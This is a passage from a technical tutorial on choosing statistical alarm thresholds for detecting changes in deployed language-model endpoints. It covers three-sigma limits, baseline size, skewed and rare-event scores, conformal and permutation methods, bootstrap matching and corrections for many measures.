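Statisticians have long known that limits based on little data give more false signals. Shewhart estimated that limits based on very few measurements would give false signals perhaps five times in 100, compared with three in 1,000 with plenty of data. He accepted this because he regarded the extra searches for a cause as a precaution while data were scarce. Proschan and Savage, in *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance*, a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, addressed the same problem for charts that have to start before much data exists. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, still found many studies that evaluated charts as if the true mean and sigma were known.

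Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, used simulation to measure how baseline size affects run length, the number of new values drawn until one falls outside the limits. For single values, which match the case of a nightly score, he repeatedly drew a baseline of each size from a normal distribution, set three-sigma limits on both sides, and drew new values until one fell outside. With known limits, run length averages 370, with a standard deviation of about 370. With limits estimated from 100 baseline values, the average rose to 574 and the standard deviation to about 1,218.

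Quesenberry warned that a longer average run comes with more false alarms soon after the start. The two thresholds above show how this can happen. Suppose a team is equally likely to get the threshold that gives a false alarm every 186 nights or the one that gives one every 3,568. Its average run length is 1,877 nights, far longer than 741, but its chance of a false alarm on the first night is 0.28%, twice the advertised rate. A few baselines with very long runs pull up the average but don't help a team with the other kind of baseline. For this reason Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, call the average run length a confusing measure for such charts and prefer the rate of false signals.

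Quesenberry recommended at least 300 baseline values, and in his simulations the run lengths came close to those for known limits only with about 2,000 values. A nightly check would take ten months to collect 300. At the average rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues observed, an endpoint has about an even chance of changing in that time, so a very long baseline is a poor choice for most people who monitor an API.

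Later work has moved from larger baselines to wider limits. In *Another Look at the EWMA Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues treat the average run length as a random variable that differs between practitioners because their baselines differ. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues also recommended a different design method in a 2015 paper on charts for averages and single values. One remedy, which Faraz describes in *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts*, is to widen the limits until the average run length for an unchanged process reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen probability.

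If the operators in the nightly example want 90% confidence that their own threshold gives no more than 0.135% false alarms, they need a multiplier of about 3.7 and a threshold of about 19.3%. A rise to 20% would then set off the alarm on only about six nights in ten. The milder correction in the table seems enough for a monitor whose false alarms take up an hour each.

### Scores that are not normal

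The 0.135% figure is the upper-tail probability for a normal distribution, and distributions with the same mean and sigma differ most in their tails. An exponential distribution, for example, is strongly skewed and has a standard deviation equal to its mean θ. Three sigmas above the mean is therefore 4θ, and the probability of exceeding it is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. A nightly check with a score like this would give a false alarm about once every 55 nights.

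Many drift scores, including Chauvin and colleagues' hourly score, are skewed to the right in this way because they measure distance from the baseline, which can't be negative. The table gives the three-sigma rule's false-alarm rate for several distribution shapes when the operators know the mean and sigma exactly.

| Distribution of the score with an unchanged model | False alarms per check |
|---|---|
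| Uniform (flat between two limits) | Never |
| Normal | 0.135% |
| Absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero | 0.9% |
| Exponential | 1.8% |
| Square of a normal variable centred on zero | 2.2% |
| Worst possible | 10% |

The worst case comes from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. Let X be the score minus its mean. For any positive number u, a score with X ≥ 3σ also has (X + u)² ≥ (3σ + u)². The average of (X + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability that X reaches 3σ is at most

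(σ² + u²) / (3σ + u)²

This bound is smallest when u = σ/3, where it equals 1/10. A score can reach this bound. Suppose a provider sent the nightly questions to a faulty server one night in ten, and the share of bad answers was always 17.5% on those nights and about 9.2% on the others. The mean would be 10% and sigma 2.5 points, as in the nightly example, but the score would reach the threshold one night in ten. If the distribution has a single peak, the bound is lower, and at most 4.9% of it lies more than three sigmas from the mean, counting both sides.

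In *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, a short defence of the rule from 1996, Wheeler plays down the problem. He relies on a rule of thumb that 99 to 100% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, however skewed the distribution. The exponential distribution falls just short, at 98.2%. Even where Wheeler's range holds, a nightly check could raise anywhere from zero to three or four false alarms a year, which is a wide range for someone who has to answer them.

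Shewhart defended his limits by arguing that averages are nearly normal even when single measurements are not. He drew 25 samples of four from each of three artificial populations (rectangular, normal and triangular), and all 75 averages stayed within the limits. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, all 75 would have stayed inside nearly half the time. His populations were also all less skewed than the exponential distribution. Even averages of four exponential values exceed their three-sigma threshold 1.0% of the time, more than seven times the rate for normal data.

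Operators can sometimes transform a skewed score before applying the three-sigma rule. If they take the cube root of an exponential score at every check, the false-alarm rate falls from 1.8% to 0.15%. A plot of 28 baseline scores is enough to reveal a skew that strong, but it can't confirm that the tail is normal at the one-in-741 level, because so few scores are unlikely to include an event that rare.

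### Rates near zero

The nightly score is the number of bad answers divided by 200, and such counts also have a right-skewed distribution. If the 200 answers were independent and equally likely to fail, the score would exceed its three-sigma threshold 0.29% of the time, about twice the rate for a normal distribution. That is tolerable, but the rule performs much worse when failures are rare.

A small difference in the estimated standard deviation can change the false-alarm rate fivefold. Suppose the operators count only dangerous answers, which average one a night out of 200. The standard deviation is 0.998 answers, so the threshold is 3.99. Four dangerous answers raise the alarm, which happens on 1.9% of nights with an unchanged model. If the baseline had given a standard deviation of 1.01, the threshold would be 4.03, the alarm would need five dangerous answers, and the false-alarm rate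 would be 0.35%.

If a model gives a dangerous answer once every 20 nights on average, sigma is about 0.22 answers and the threshold is 0.72. Any dangerous answer exceeds that threshold, so the alarm sounds about once in 20 nights. If the baseline contains no dangerous answers, the estimated sigma and the threshold are both zero. But a baseline of 5,600 answers over 28 nights with no dangerous ones is still compatible with a true rate of 0.05%, at which an unchanged model would give a dangerous answer one night in ten.

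The lower limit also stops working. In one of Shewhart's examples, an average of 1.09% of a product was defective over a year, and the lower limit came out at −0.32%, so he set it to zero. The upper limit of 2.50% was still useful, since May's share exceeded it at 3.01%, and engineers later found at least some of the causes of trouble in that year's record. Judging by the width of his limits, Shewhart sampled roughly 500 items a month, of which about five would typically be defective.

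Calculating the threshold directly from the binomial distribution corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't make up for the lack of information. With an average of one dangerous answer a night, the threshold would have to be six to keep false alarms below 0.135%. If the true rate then tripled, the alarm would sound on only about 8% of nights. The operators would do better to add questions that are likely to provoke the failure, or to add up the counts over a week. They could also chart the time between failures, an approach that *Properties of the exponential EWMA chart with parameter estimation* examines for factories with very few defects. When failures occur at random, those times follow an exponential distribution, so the ordinary three-sigma limits don't suit them.

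### Using the wrong sigma

Sigma must be the standard deviation of the quantity that the detector compares with the threshold. In the nightly example, that quantity is the share of bad answers in a night's run. A single answer, marked 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable, has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30 percentage points. If the operators calculated sigma from these single marks, the threshold would be 10% + 3 × 30 points, or 100%, and the alarm could not sound even if every answer was bad.

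The opposite mistake is to use the standard error of the baseline mean, which is 2.5/√28, or about 0.47 points. The standard error measures how precisely the operators know the mean, not how much individual nights vary around it. Using it would set the threshold at 11.4%, which an unchanged model would exceed on more than a quarter of nights.

Smoothing the score can also cause a mismatch. If the operators switch to a seven-night average but keep the threshold of 17.5%, they are using a nightly sigma for a weekly average. If the nights are independent, the weekly average has a sigma of 0.94 points, so its three-sigma threshold should be 12.8%. Under the old threshold, the failure rate could rise to 15% and stay there for months without an alarm.

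*AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts the load on cloud servers and updates its model when the forecasts get worse. Its detector compares the average of the last 20 forecast errors with a threshold based on errors from a validation set. In the first version, the threshold was the mean plus one sigma, which is lower than the mean plus three sigmas, but the detector still never triggered in any of four simulated kinds of drift. The threshold seems to have been too high because sigma was about 0.03, while the drift typically raised the error by only about 0.005.

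Miao and colleagues blamed the high variance of the errors and concluded that thresholds set at the mean plus a multiple of sigma essentially never trigger on real drift at cloud scale. They don't mention that their sigma described single errors, while the detector tested an average of 20. If the errors were independent, the average would have a sigma of 0.03/√20, or about 0.0067, and their one-sigma threshold would be about four and a half of these sigmas above the mean. Errors from neighbouring minutes are probably correlated, so the true figure is likely lower, but the mismatch explains at least part of the lack of alarms.

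Under the same assumption of independence, a rise of 0.005 is only three quarters of a sigma. Even with the correct sigma, a three-sigma threshold would have caught it on only about 1% of checks, and a one-sigma threshold on about 40%.

Miao and colleagues dropped sigma and set the detector to trigger whenever the recent average exceeded the baseline mean. With an unchanged model, that would happen about half the time, which would be intolerable if a person had to investigate each alarm. A false alarm wastes very little time in AdaptLSTM because it only starts one small training step that takes about 40 milliseconds.

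Sigma can also be wrong because the process changed during the baseline. Shewhart had 204 measurements of electrical insulation whose level had shifted over the series. The standard deviation of the whole series was 465, but his estimate from the spread within groups of four consecutive measurements was 328. For single values, Quesenberry similarly averaged the absolute differences between consecutive values and multiplied the result by 0.8865. For the nightly baseline that jumps from 10% to 15% halfway through, this method lowers sigma from 3.5 points to about 2.6.

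This method underestimates sigma when neighbouring nights resemble each other, because the differences between them are too small. With a correlation of 0.25 between one night and the next, sigma would come out at about 2.2 points and the threshold at 16.5%. The operators can calculate sigma both ways and, if the results differ widely, look at the plot again before setting any threshold.

### What the rule catches in one night

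If a change raises the mean score by δ and leaves sigma alone, the detection rate for one check is

P(alarm) = Φ(δ/σ − 3)

The rise uses up part of the three sigmas between the old mean and the threshold, and chance has to supply the rest. For the nightly example, with independent nights, the formula gives:

| Rise in the share of bad answers | Detection rate per night | Average nights until the alarm |
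|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 2.3% | 44 |
| 5 points | 16% | 6.3 |
| 7.5 points | 50% | 2 |
| 9.6 points | 80% | 1.25 |
| 12.5 points | 98% | 1.02 |

A 5-point rise means that the model gives 50% more bad answers than it used to. Users might well notice, but the alarm sounds on only 16% of nights. The average wait for an alarm is 6.3 nights, and about three such changes in ten would go a full week without one. The minimum detectable change, at the usual 80% chance of detection on a single night, is 9.6 points, which is nearly a doubling of the failure rate.

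Sigma would not stay the same after a change, because the random variation in the answers grows as the failure rate moves towards 50%. If the night-to-night part of the variation stays at 1.3 points, allowing for this growth changes the detection rate only slightly, from 16% to about 19% for a 5-point rise and from 84% to about 79% for a 10-point rise. The wider curve raises the detection rate when the new mean is below the threshold and lowers it when the new mean is above.

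Estimating the threshold from baseline data usually delays detection. In Quesenberry's simulations, a two-sigma shift took an average of 6.3 checks to detect with known limits, 8.7 with limits estimated from 50 baseline values, and 12 with limits estimated from 30.

Asking every question four times a night cuts sigma to about 1.7 points. This lowers the threshold to 15.1% and the minimum detectable change to 6.5 points without raising the nominal false-alarm rate. Methods that add up evidence over several nights, such as CUSUM (a running total of deviations from the mean), catch small lasting changes sooner.

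### Three sigmas as a default

The best argument for the rule is that operators need only the mean and standard deviation from a month of runs, and anyone can check their arithmetic. Quantile thresholds, which operators read off the sorted baseline scores, don't assume a normal curve, but they need hundreds of runs to locate a one-in-741 threshold. With only 28 runs, operators have to assume something about the tail, and a normal curve is a reasonable assumption for a score that averages many answers and stays well away from zero.

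Critics of the rule object that textbooks present it as if its conditions always held. *Monitoring the Process Mean When Standards Are Unknown*, a study of the standard pair of factory charts for a process's average and range, finds three faults in the usual instructions. They ignore the error in the estimated limits, assume that both charted quantities are normally distributed, and tell the engineer to run the two charts together without allowing for the false alarms of both. The paper proposes new multipliers that account for all three problems but keeps the basic form of the rule.

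The objection to the number three itself is harder to answer with a correction, because it comes from Shewhart's own reasoning. He chose three as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes, and how much each of these matters varies enormously between AI monitors. Three would have been a poor choice for both Chauvin and colleagues and Miao and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues' strict limit of 12 standard deviations suited changes that nobody could confirm, while Miao and colleagues could set thresholds without using standard deviations because their alarms took almost no effort to answer.

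A multiplier of three is a fair place to start when a person has to read replies after each alarm, as in the nightly example. The operators should use the corrected multiplier of 3.4 for their 28 nights, or accept that the plain rule will give about one false alarm a year instead of one every two years. They should also record the figure of 9.6 points next to the threshold. If a smaller rise would harm their users, a nightly three-sigma alarm on 200 questions is not enough protection, however carefully they estimate sigma.

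## Thresholds taken from the baseline distribution itself

The three-sigma rule summarises the baseline by its mean and standard deviation and assumes the tail follows a normal curve. Operators who doubt that assumption can set the threshold from the baseline scores or answers themselves, by ranking, reshuffling or resampling them. These methods don't extrapolate the tail beyond the data, so a short baseline can't support a very low false-alarm rate.

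### The highest baseline run as a threshold

To use an empirical quantile, operators sort the scores from their clean baseline runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed. The strictest choice is the highest score, so the alarm sounds only when a new score is higher than every score in the baseline.

A counting argument gives the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the n baseline scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance as any other of being the highest:

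P(false alarm) = 1/(n + 1)

If the threshold is the k-th highest of n baseline scores, the probability of a false alarm on a new run is k/(n + 1). Ties can lower this probability but not raise it, provided the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general version, which holds for any distribution and any number of runs. The false alarm rate is therefore the same for the skewed scores and rare failures that make the three-sigma rule unreliable.

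| Clean runs | False alarms per check, threshold at the highest run |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 28 | 3.4% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 740 | 0.135% |

Matching the nominal false-alarm rate of a three-sigma threshold takes 740 baseline runs, or just over two years of nightly checks. At the average rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues observed, an endpoint has about an 83% chance of changing in that time.

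In the nightly example, the highest of 28 normally distributed scores would be about 15% on average. After a rise to 20%, the score would exceed that maximum on about 96% of nights, compared with 84% for the 17.5% threshold. But the operators would also get about one false alarm a month.

This limit is easy to miss because many statistics packages will return a 99.9th percentile for only 28 scores, a number between the two highest. The false-alarm rate at that threshold is at least 3.4% rather than the intended 0.1%.

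### The conformal rank rule

Conformal methods turn the same counting argument into a p-value, the probability that an unchanged model would produce a score at least as extreme. For a new score S and baseline scores S₁ to Sₙ,

p = (1 + number of baseline scores ≥ S) / (n + 1)

The alarm sounds when p is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate α. With 199 runs and α at 1%, the new score must exceed the second-highest run. With 28 runs, p can't fall below 1/29, so an alarm set at 1% never sounds. That is inconvenient, but better than an alarm whose actual false-alarm rate is several times α.

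Like the corrected three-sigma multiplier, the rank rule achieves its intended false-alarm rate only on average over possible baselines. With the threshold at the highest score from 28 baseline runs, the false-alarm rate is above 7.9% for one baseline in ten and below 0.4% for another one in ten. The chance of at least one false alarm in the next 28 nights is exactly one half, because the highest of 56 exchangeable scores is equally likely to fall in either 28-night period.

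*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a correction for detectors of unusual inputs. The false-alarm rate of a particular baseline follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, so a computer can search for a stricter limit on p that keeps the rate below target with a chosen confidence. For a threshold at the highest run, the condition for 90% confidence is

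(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.1

A 5% false-alarm rate requires 45 baseline runs, and a 0.135% rate requires about 1,700. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports a similar result for the share of alarms that are false. In its experiments, uncorrected p-values kept that share on target for individual users only when the baseline was very large, while corrected p-values kept it on target for at least 90% of users.

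A threshold based on ranks is still vulnerable to faults in the baseline. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that abnormal scores in the baseline usually make the alarm not sensitive enough, because they tend to be high and raise the threshold. In the nightly example, one faulty night at 20% would set the threshold at 20%. The three-sigma threshold would rise almost as far, to about 19.7%, because the same night inflates sigma.

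### The permutation test

A permutation test needs no long record of scores. It compares two sets of replies and asks how often a random division of the same replies would produce as large a difference. The log-probability test of Chauvin and colleagues works as follows:

1. The tester sends the letter "x" N times before the possible change and N times after it, and asks for one output token each time. In the researchers' experiments, N was 10.
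2. Each reply comes with log probabilities for only the likeliest candidates, between 5 and 20 of them on the endpoints they found. If a token from another reply is missing, the tester fills the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing token can't have been likelier.
3. The tester calculates the same score S as in the hourly monitor, the mean absolute difference between the two groups' average log probabilities for each token.
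4. The tester pools the 2N replies, splits them at random into two new groups of N, and calculates the score again. Each reply keeps all its log probabilities together.
5. After B random splits, the p-value is the share of splits whose score is at least S. If it is below α, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

Suppose there is only one candidate token, with log probabilities of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 before and −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7 after. The averages are −1.1 and −1.6, so S is 0.5. Six replies can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with before and after swapped give a difference of 0.5, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Three replies on each side can therefore never trigger an alarm at 5%, however much the model has changed. Ten on each side allow 184,756 splits and a p-value as low as about 0.001%.

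With 1,000 random splits, the formula in step 5 gives zero whenever no split reaches S, which overstates the evidence. Counting the real grouping as one more split gives (1 + number of splits ≥ S)/(B + 1), which can't be zero. This has the same form as the conformal p-value because the rank rule is a permutation test in which one group contains a single score.

### Replies that share a night

A permutation test can avoid the need for 740 runs by reshuffling replies, which are plentiful, instead of nights, but only if replies from different nights are exchangeable. Otherwise, reshuffling mixes each night's conditions across both groups, so any difference between the nights looks like a change in the model.

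Suppose the operators in the nightly example compare two nights by reshuffling their answers, with α set at 5% for a rise. Reshuffling captures the 2.1 points of chance variation in the answers but not the 1.3 points of variation between nights, so the alarm would sound on about 8% of comparisons even if the model had not changed. If they asked every question four times, the rate would be about 15%, because repeating questions reduces only the chance variation.

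*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a permutation test to monitor live endpoints. Each check sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the first token of every reply into a vector. For each prompt, the monitor calculates the energy distance between the current and baseline vectors, which is twice the average distance between the two groups minus the average distance within each. It sums these distances over the prompts and compares the total with totals recalculated after shuffling replies between the two groups. Replies are shuffled only within each prompt, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for a change over time. The monitor then combines the p-values from successive checks before it declares a change.

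On a model that the researchers hosted themselves, this produced no false alarms. Results on live endpoints were less clear. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on the provider DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that when a provider spreads requests over different machines, it can be hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable". An alarm that goes off at every check can't help find the next real change, even if each p-value is correct.

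Operators can check for this problem by running the test on pairs of nights from the clean baseline. If far more than 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05, they should compare a new night's S with the S values from those pairs. The effective sample size is then the number of nights again.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap draws simulated samples from the baseline with replacement, so some items appear several times in a sample and others not at all. Operators calculate the drift score for each sample and take the threshold from the distribution of those scores.

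The threshold depends heavily on what is resampled. If the operators in the nightly example resample their 28 nightly scores, no draw can exceed the highest score, so they learn nothing new about the tail. If they instead draw 200 answers at a time from the 5,600 in the record, they can get totals higher than any night's. But these draws again leave out the differences between nights, and a 0.135% threshold would be about 16.4%, as low as the one from a single afternoon of runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that bootstrap methods need regularity conditions that conformal methods do not.

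Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, use resampling to allow for the error in a threshold estimated from limited data. They treat the baseline as if it were the true process, draw many simulated baselines from it, and measure how far the threshold from each one falls short of the threshold needed. Adding a margin that covers, say, 90% of the shortfalls gives operators about 90% confidence that their own false-alarm rate does not exceed the target. The method suits charts for which nobody has worked out a corrected multiplier, including those based on running totals or regression models.

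### Copying the production comparison

Whatever the operators resample, the imitation comparison has to use the same sample sizes as the real one. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how badly a mismatch can go. Their detector watches the written reasoning of AI agents. It turns each piece of reasoning into a vector, averages the vectors from a validation set to get a baseline g, and averages the latest 100 vectors from production to get p. The drift score is

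D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

which is zero when the two averages point in the same direction.

For the riskiest agents, the baseline has 500 vectors. One way to set the threshold is to split these vectors into random halves many times, calculate D between the halves each time, and take the 95th percentile of the results. An unchanged agent should exceed this threshold 5% of the time, but it did so about 90% of the time.

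The difference in sample sizes causes this. For an unchanged agent, the typical size of D is proportional to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the two sample sizes. That sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the production comparison, which is 50% larger. Because the vectors have 128 dimensions, the values of D cluster tightly, and the 95th percentile for the halves is only about 1.2 times their average. Most production scores from an unchanged agent are therefore above that percentile. A rough calculation that treats the dimensions as independent puts the share at 94%, close to the reported figure.

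The matched bootstrap corrects the mismatch. It draws 500 vectors with replacement and averages them, draws another 100 and averages those, and records D between the two averages. The threshold is the 95th percentile of D over 1,000 repetitions.

Splitting the baseline in half can also set the threshold too high. For the least risky agents, the baseline had only 50 vectors, so each half had 25 and was noisier than any sample in production. For one agent that had drifted, the half-split threshold was 0.126, while the matched threshold was about 0.052. The higher threshold reduced a serious alarm to a mild one.

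Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated all of these results with random synthetic vectors and ran no language model. With the matched thresholds, none of the 10 unchanged agents raised an alarm and all 7 drifted ones did, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. This is weak evidence that the false-alarm rates are right, because the drift was large and thresholds with exactly the intended rates (5%, 1% or 10%, depending on the agent's risk) would give no false alarms among those 10 agents only about 55% of the time. The sample-size arithmetic is stronger evidence. The researchers also warn that the method can be too optimistic when neighbouring production data resemble each other. They suggest a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive data to preserve the resemblance.

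The same care applies to the nightly example if the score becomes the difference between tonight's result and the baseline mean. The operators should then compare each baseline night with the mean of the other 27. Comparing one half of the baseline with the other would be wrong because averages of 14 nights vary far less than single nights.

### When the normal formula is enough

Sometimes the noise is normally distributed, and counting clean runs gives the same result as the formula. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors on a schedule written by a language model. To catch tampered reports, a detector compares each sensor's reported path loss (how much its radio signal weakens on the way) with the value expected from the drones' positions.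 The drift score is the largest of the 20 absolute differences in each time slot.

The simulated measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 decibels. For the largest of N such differences and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is

σ × Φ⁻¹(½[1 + (1 − α)^(1/N)])

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With N at 20 and α at 1%, the formula gives 1.740 decibels. The 99th percentile of the clean runs was 1.787. The clean runs covered about 600 time slots, so only about six scores lay above the percentile, and a gap this small is within the error of the count. Homaei and colleagues added a 5% margin and used 1.877. In new clean runs, 0.22% of slots exceeded that, compared with the 0.35% that the formula predicts.

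The agreement is unsurprising, since the simulator drew its noise from the same normal distribution that the formula assumes. Real receivers might behave differently. The formula also had to describe the largest of the 20 sensor readings, because the detector used that value. A threshold that gives one sensor a 1% false alarm rate, about 1.29 decibels, would have raised a false alarm in 18% of slots.

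The same study also limited how long any sensor could go without a visit, setting the limit at 18 slots, the longest wait in the clean runs. If all 600 slots in those runs were exchangeable with new clean slots, at most 0.17% of the new slots would exceed the limit, but 1.0% did. A likely reason is that a long wait builds up over consecutive slots, so 600 slots from only 20 separate runs contained much less information than 600 independent slots would.

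### Thresholds fixed by hand

Some monitors use a fixed threshold instead of deriving one from clean runs. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) sorts a model's replies into five kinds of behaviour and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies of each kind. Entropy is zero when all the replies are of one kind and rises as they spread more evenly across the five. The monitor calculates entropy from 50 replies at each step and raises an alarm when it changes by more than 0.001 nats from one step to the next.

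That limit is far below the noise in 50 replies. The entropy is zero if all 50 are of one kind and 0.098 nats if one differs, which is about a hundred times the limit. If an unchanged model gives a second kind of reply 2% of the time, two successive sets of 50 will contain different numbers of such replies about 69% of the time, and each difference will raise the alarm. In Fadli's measurements, the drift rates of the four tuned models had a standard deviation of 0.001 nats per step across trials, as large as the limit. Fadli calls the limit tunable and suggests values from 0.0005 to 0.002 depending on the risk. But the noise in 50 replies doesn't depend on the risk, so a stricter limit also needs more replies.

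A fixed limit is easier to defend when operators can calculate what an unchanged model might do. In their 2026 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared three new replies a day with 50 reference replies, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They counted a lasting change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. If a prompt's reference replies divide evenly between two tokens, three new replies using only those tokens can be at most 0.5 away, so an unchanged model can reach the limit but not cross it. Real prompts are less evenly balanced, but the four-day requirement gives some protection against chance.

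Constants are also useful for ignoring changes too small to matter. In the 2025 monitor, Chauvin and colleagues required a score above 1.0 for this reason. The operators in the nightly example could likewise decide to ignore rises of less than 3 points. They would base that decision on their users' needs, but they would still need the baseline to tell whether a 3-point rise was unusual for a night. The few operators who have enough labelled examples of past changes could also use them to tune a threshold.

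### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how many independent runs the operators have and whether the score is a single number or a comparison between two sets of replies.

| Baseline and score | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| About 20 to 50 runs; an average well away from zero | Three sigmas with the corrected multiplier |
| About 20 to 50 runs; a skewed score | A transformation, or the highest run with a second check |
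| 100 to several hundred independent runs; any score | Conformal rank rule at about 1% |
| 740 or more independent runs; any score | Conformal rank rule at the three-sigma rate |
| Two sets of replies gathered under the same conditions | Permutation test |
| An average of many items, compared with a baseline average | Matched bootstrap, in blocks if neighbouring items are alike |

When windows overlap, a baseline contains fewer independent runs than scores. The hourly log-probability monitor produces 740 scores in a month from overlapping windows, but 740 comparisons that share no data would take about four years.

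When the score is skewed and the baseline is short, the operators can fit a more flexible curve than the normal distribution. *Empirical Non-Parametric Control Charts* (2007) describes such curves as satisfactory for a broad range of distributions and uses methods that fit no curve only when the flexible curves fail. *A Comparison of Shewhart Control Charts* (2000) also tests limits based on extreme-value theory, which models the tail separately. With 28 runs, though, the shape of any fitted tail depends mostly on assumptions.

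Requiring two nights in a row above the highest of 28 runs before raising the alarm can be a better remedy. The chance that an unchanged model exceeds that maximum on both nights of any given pair is 2/(29 × 30), or 0.23%, whatever the shape of the distribution. A lasting rise to 20% would still trigger the alarm on at least 92% of pairs. The alarm comes a day later, and it misses any fault that lasts only one night.

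For the nightly example, the corrected three-sigma threshold of 18.4% is still the sensible choice. The sorted scores can help check whether the normal curve fits. If it does, fewer than 4% of 28-night baselines will contain a night above their own three-sigma threshold. Operators who find such a night should read its replies before trusting the multiplier.

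## Repeated checks and many measures

The three-sigma rule's nominal rate of one false alarm in 741 checks applies to a single score, such as the share of unacceptable answers. Most operators also want to track refusals, reply length, broken formatting, answers in the wrong language, and how each of these differs between groups of users, so they can easily end up with thirty measures. Every added measure and every further check is another chance for a false alarm.

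### How false alarms add up

Suppose that the operators watch 30 independent measures, each with its own three-sigma threshold. An unchanged model stays quiet on a given night only if all 30 scores stay below their thresholds, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)³⁰ = 4.0%

The operators would get a false alarm about every 25 nights instead of every two years. Checking more often also increases false alarms. A single measure checked every hour at three sigma gives about 12 false alarms a year if the hours are independent. Even a nightly check of one measure has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

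The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target false-alarm rate for all the measures together by the number of measures. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To bring the overall rate back to 0.135% a night, each of the 30 measures can have a rate of only 0.0045%, which requires a threshold of 3.9 sigmas instead of three.

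In the nightly example, the alarm threshold rises from 17.5% to 19.8% unacceptable answers. The chance of detecting a 5-point rise on any given night falls from 16% to 2.8%, so the average wait for an alarm grows from 6 nights to 36. A 10-point rise sets off the alarm on 53% of nights, down from 84%.

Correcting for many measures raises the threshold more when the baseline is short. With mean and sigma estimated from 28 nights, the multiplier for a false-alarm rate of 0.0045% is about 4.7, compared with 3.4 for a single measure, and the threshold is 21.7%. That threshold also assumes the normal curve holds for an event expected once in 22,000 nights. Using the highest baseline run as the threshold instead would require about 22,000 runs, or 60 years of nightly runs.

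It is therefore worth asking whether anyone would act on each measure's alarm. The operators can also divide the false-alarm rate unequally, since the Bonferroni correction only requires that the parts add up to the total. If they give 0.1% to the share of unacceptable answers and split the remaining 0.035% evenly among the other 29 measures, the threshold for unacceptable answers is 3.1 sigmas, and a 5-point rise triggers an alarm on 14% of nights. The threshold for each of the other measures is 4.2 sigmas. This seems better than an equal split when one measure matters much more than the rest.

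### Measures that move together

In practice, measures are rarely independent. Heavy load at the provider may lengthen replies, break formatting and produce wrong answers at the same time. Even when measures are correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of their separate false-alarm chances, so the Bonferroni correction remains valid, though it can be stricter than necessary.

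Suppose that the 30 measures come from 30 lists of questions like the one in the nightly example, and that the 1.3 points of night-to-night variation affect all the lists alike. Any two measures then have a correlation of about 0.28. If the scores are normal, the chance of a false alarm on a given night falls from 4.0% to 3.4%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.6%, and with 0.9 it is 0.7%. The measures still exceed their thresholds an average of about 15 times a year in total, but on fewer nights.

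At strict thresholds, correlation between measures barely lowers the multiplier. For a total rate of 0.135%, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it only from 3.92 to 3.88, because normal variables with a moderate correlation seldom reach extreme values on the same night. The operators benefit much only when the measures are nearly copies of each other, and then it is simpler to drop some of them.

Correlation also affects what the operators gain by combining measures. If a change raises all 30 scores by one sigma, few of them will cross a threshold of 3.9 sigmas. But the average of 30 independent standardised scores has a standard deviation of only 0.18, so a three-sigma threshold on that average would catch the change on 99% of nights. With a correlation of 0.28, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.55, and a three-sigma threshold would catch the change on only 12% of nights. The average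 also barely moves when a change affects only one measure. A five-sigma jump in one of the 30 shifts it by just 0.17.

### The false discovery rate

Instead of limiting the chance of any false alarm, operators can limit the share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the standard procedure for this in 1995. The operators calculate a p-value for each of the m measures and sort them from smallest to largest. They find the highest rank i for which

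p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/m

and flag that measure and all those with smaller p-values. If the measures are independent, at most a share q of the flagged measures will be false on average. The guarantee also covers some forms of positive correlation.

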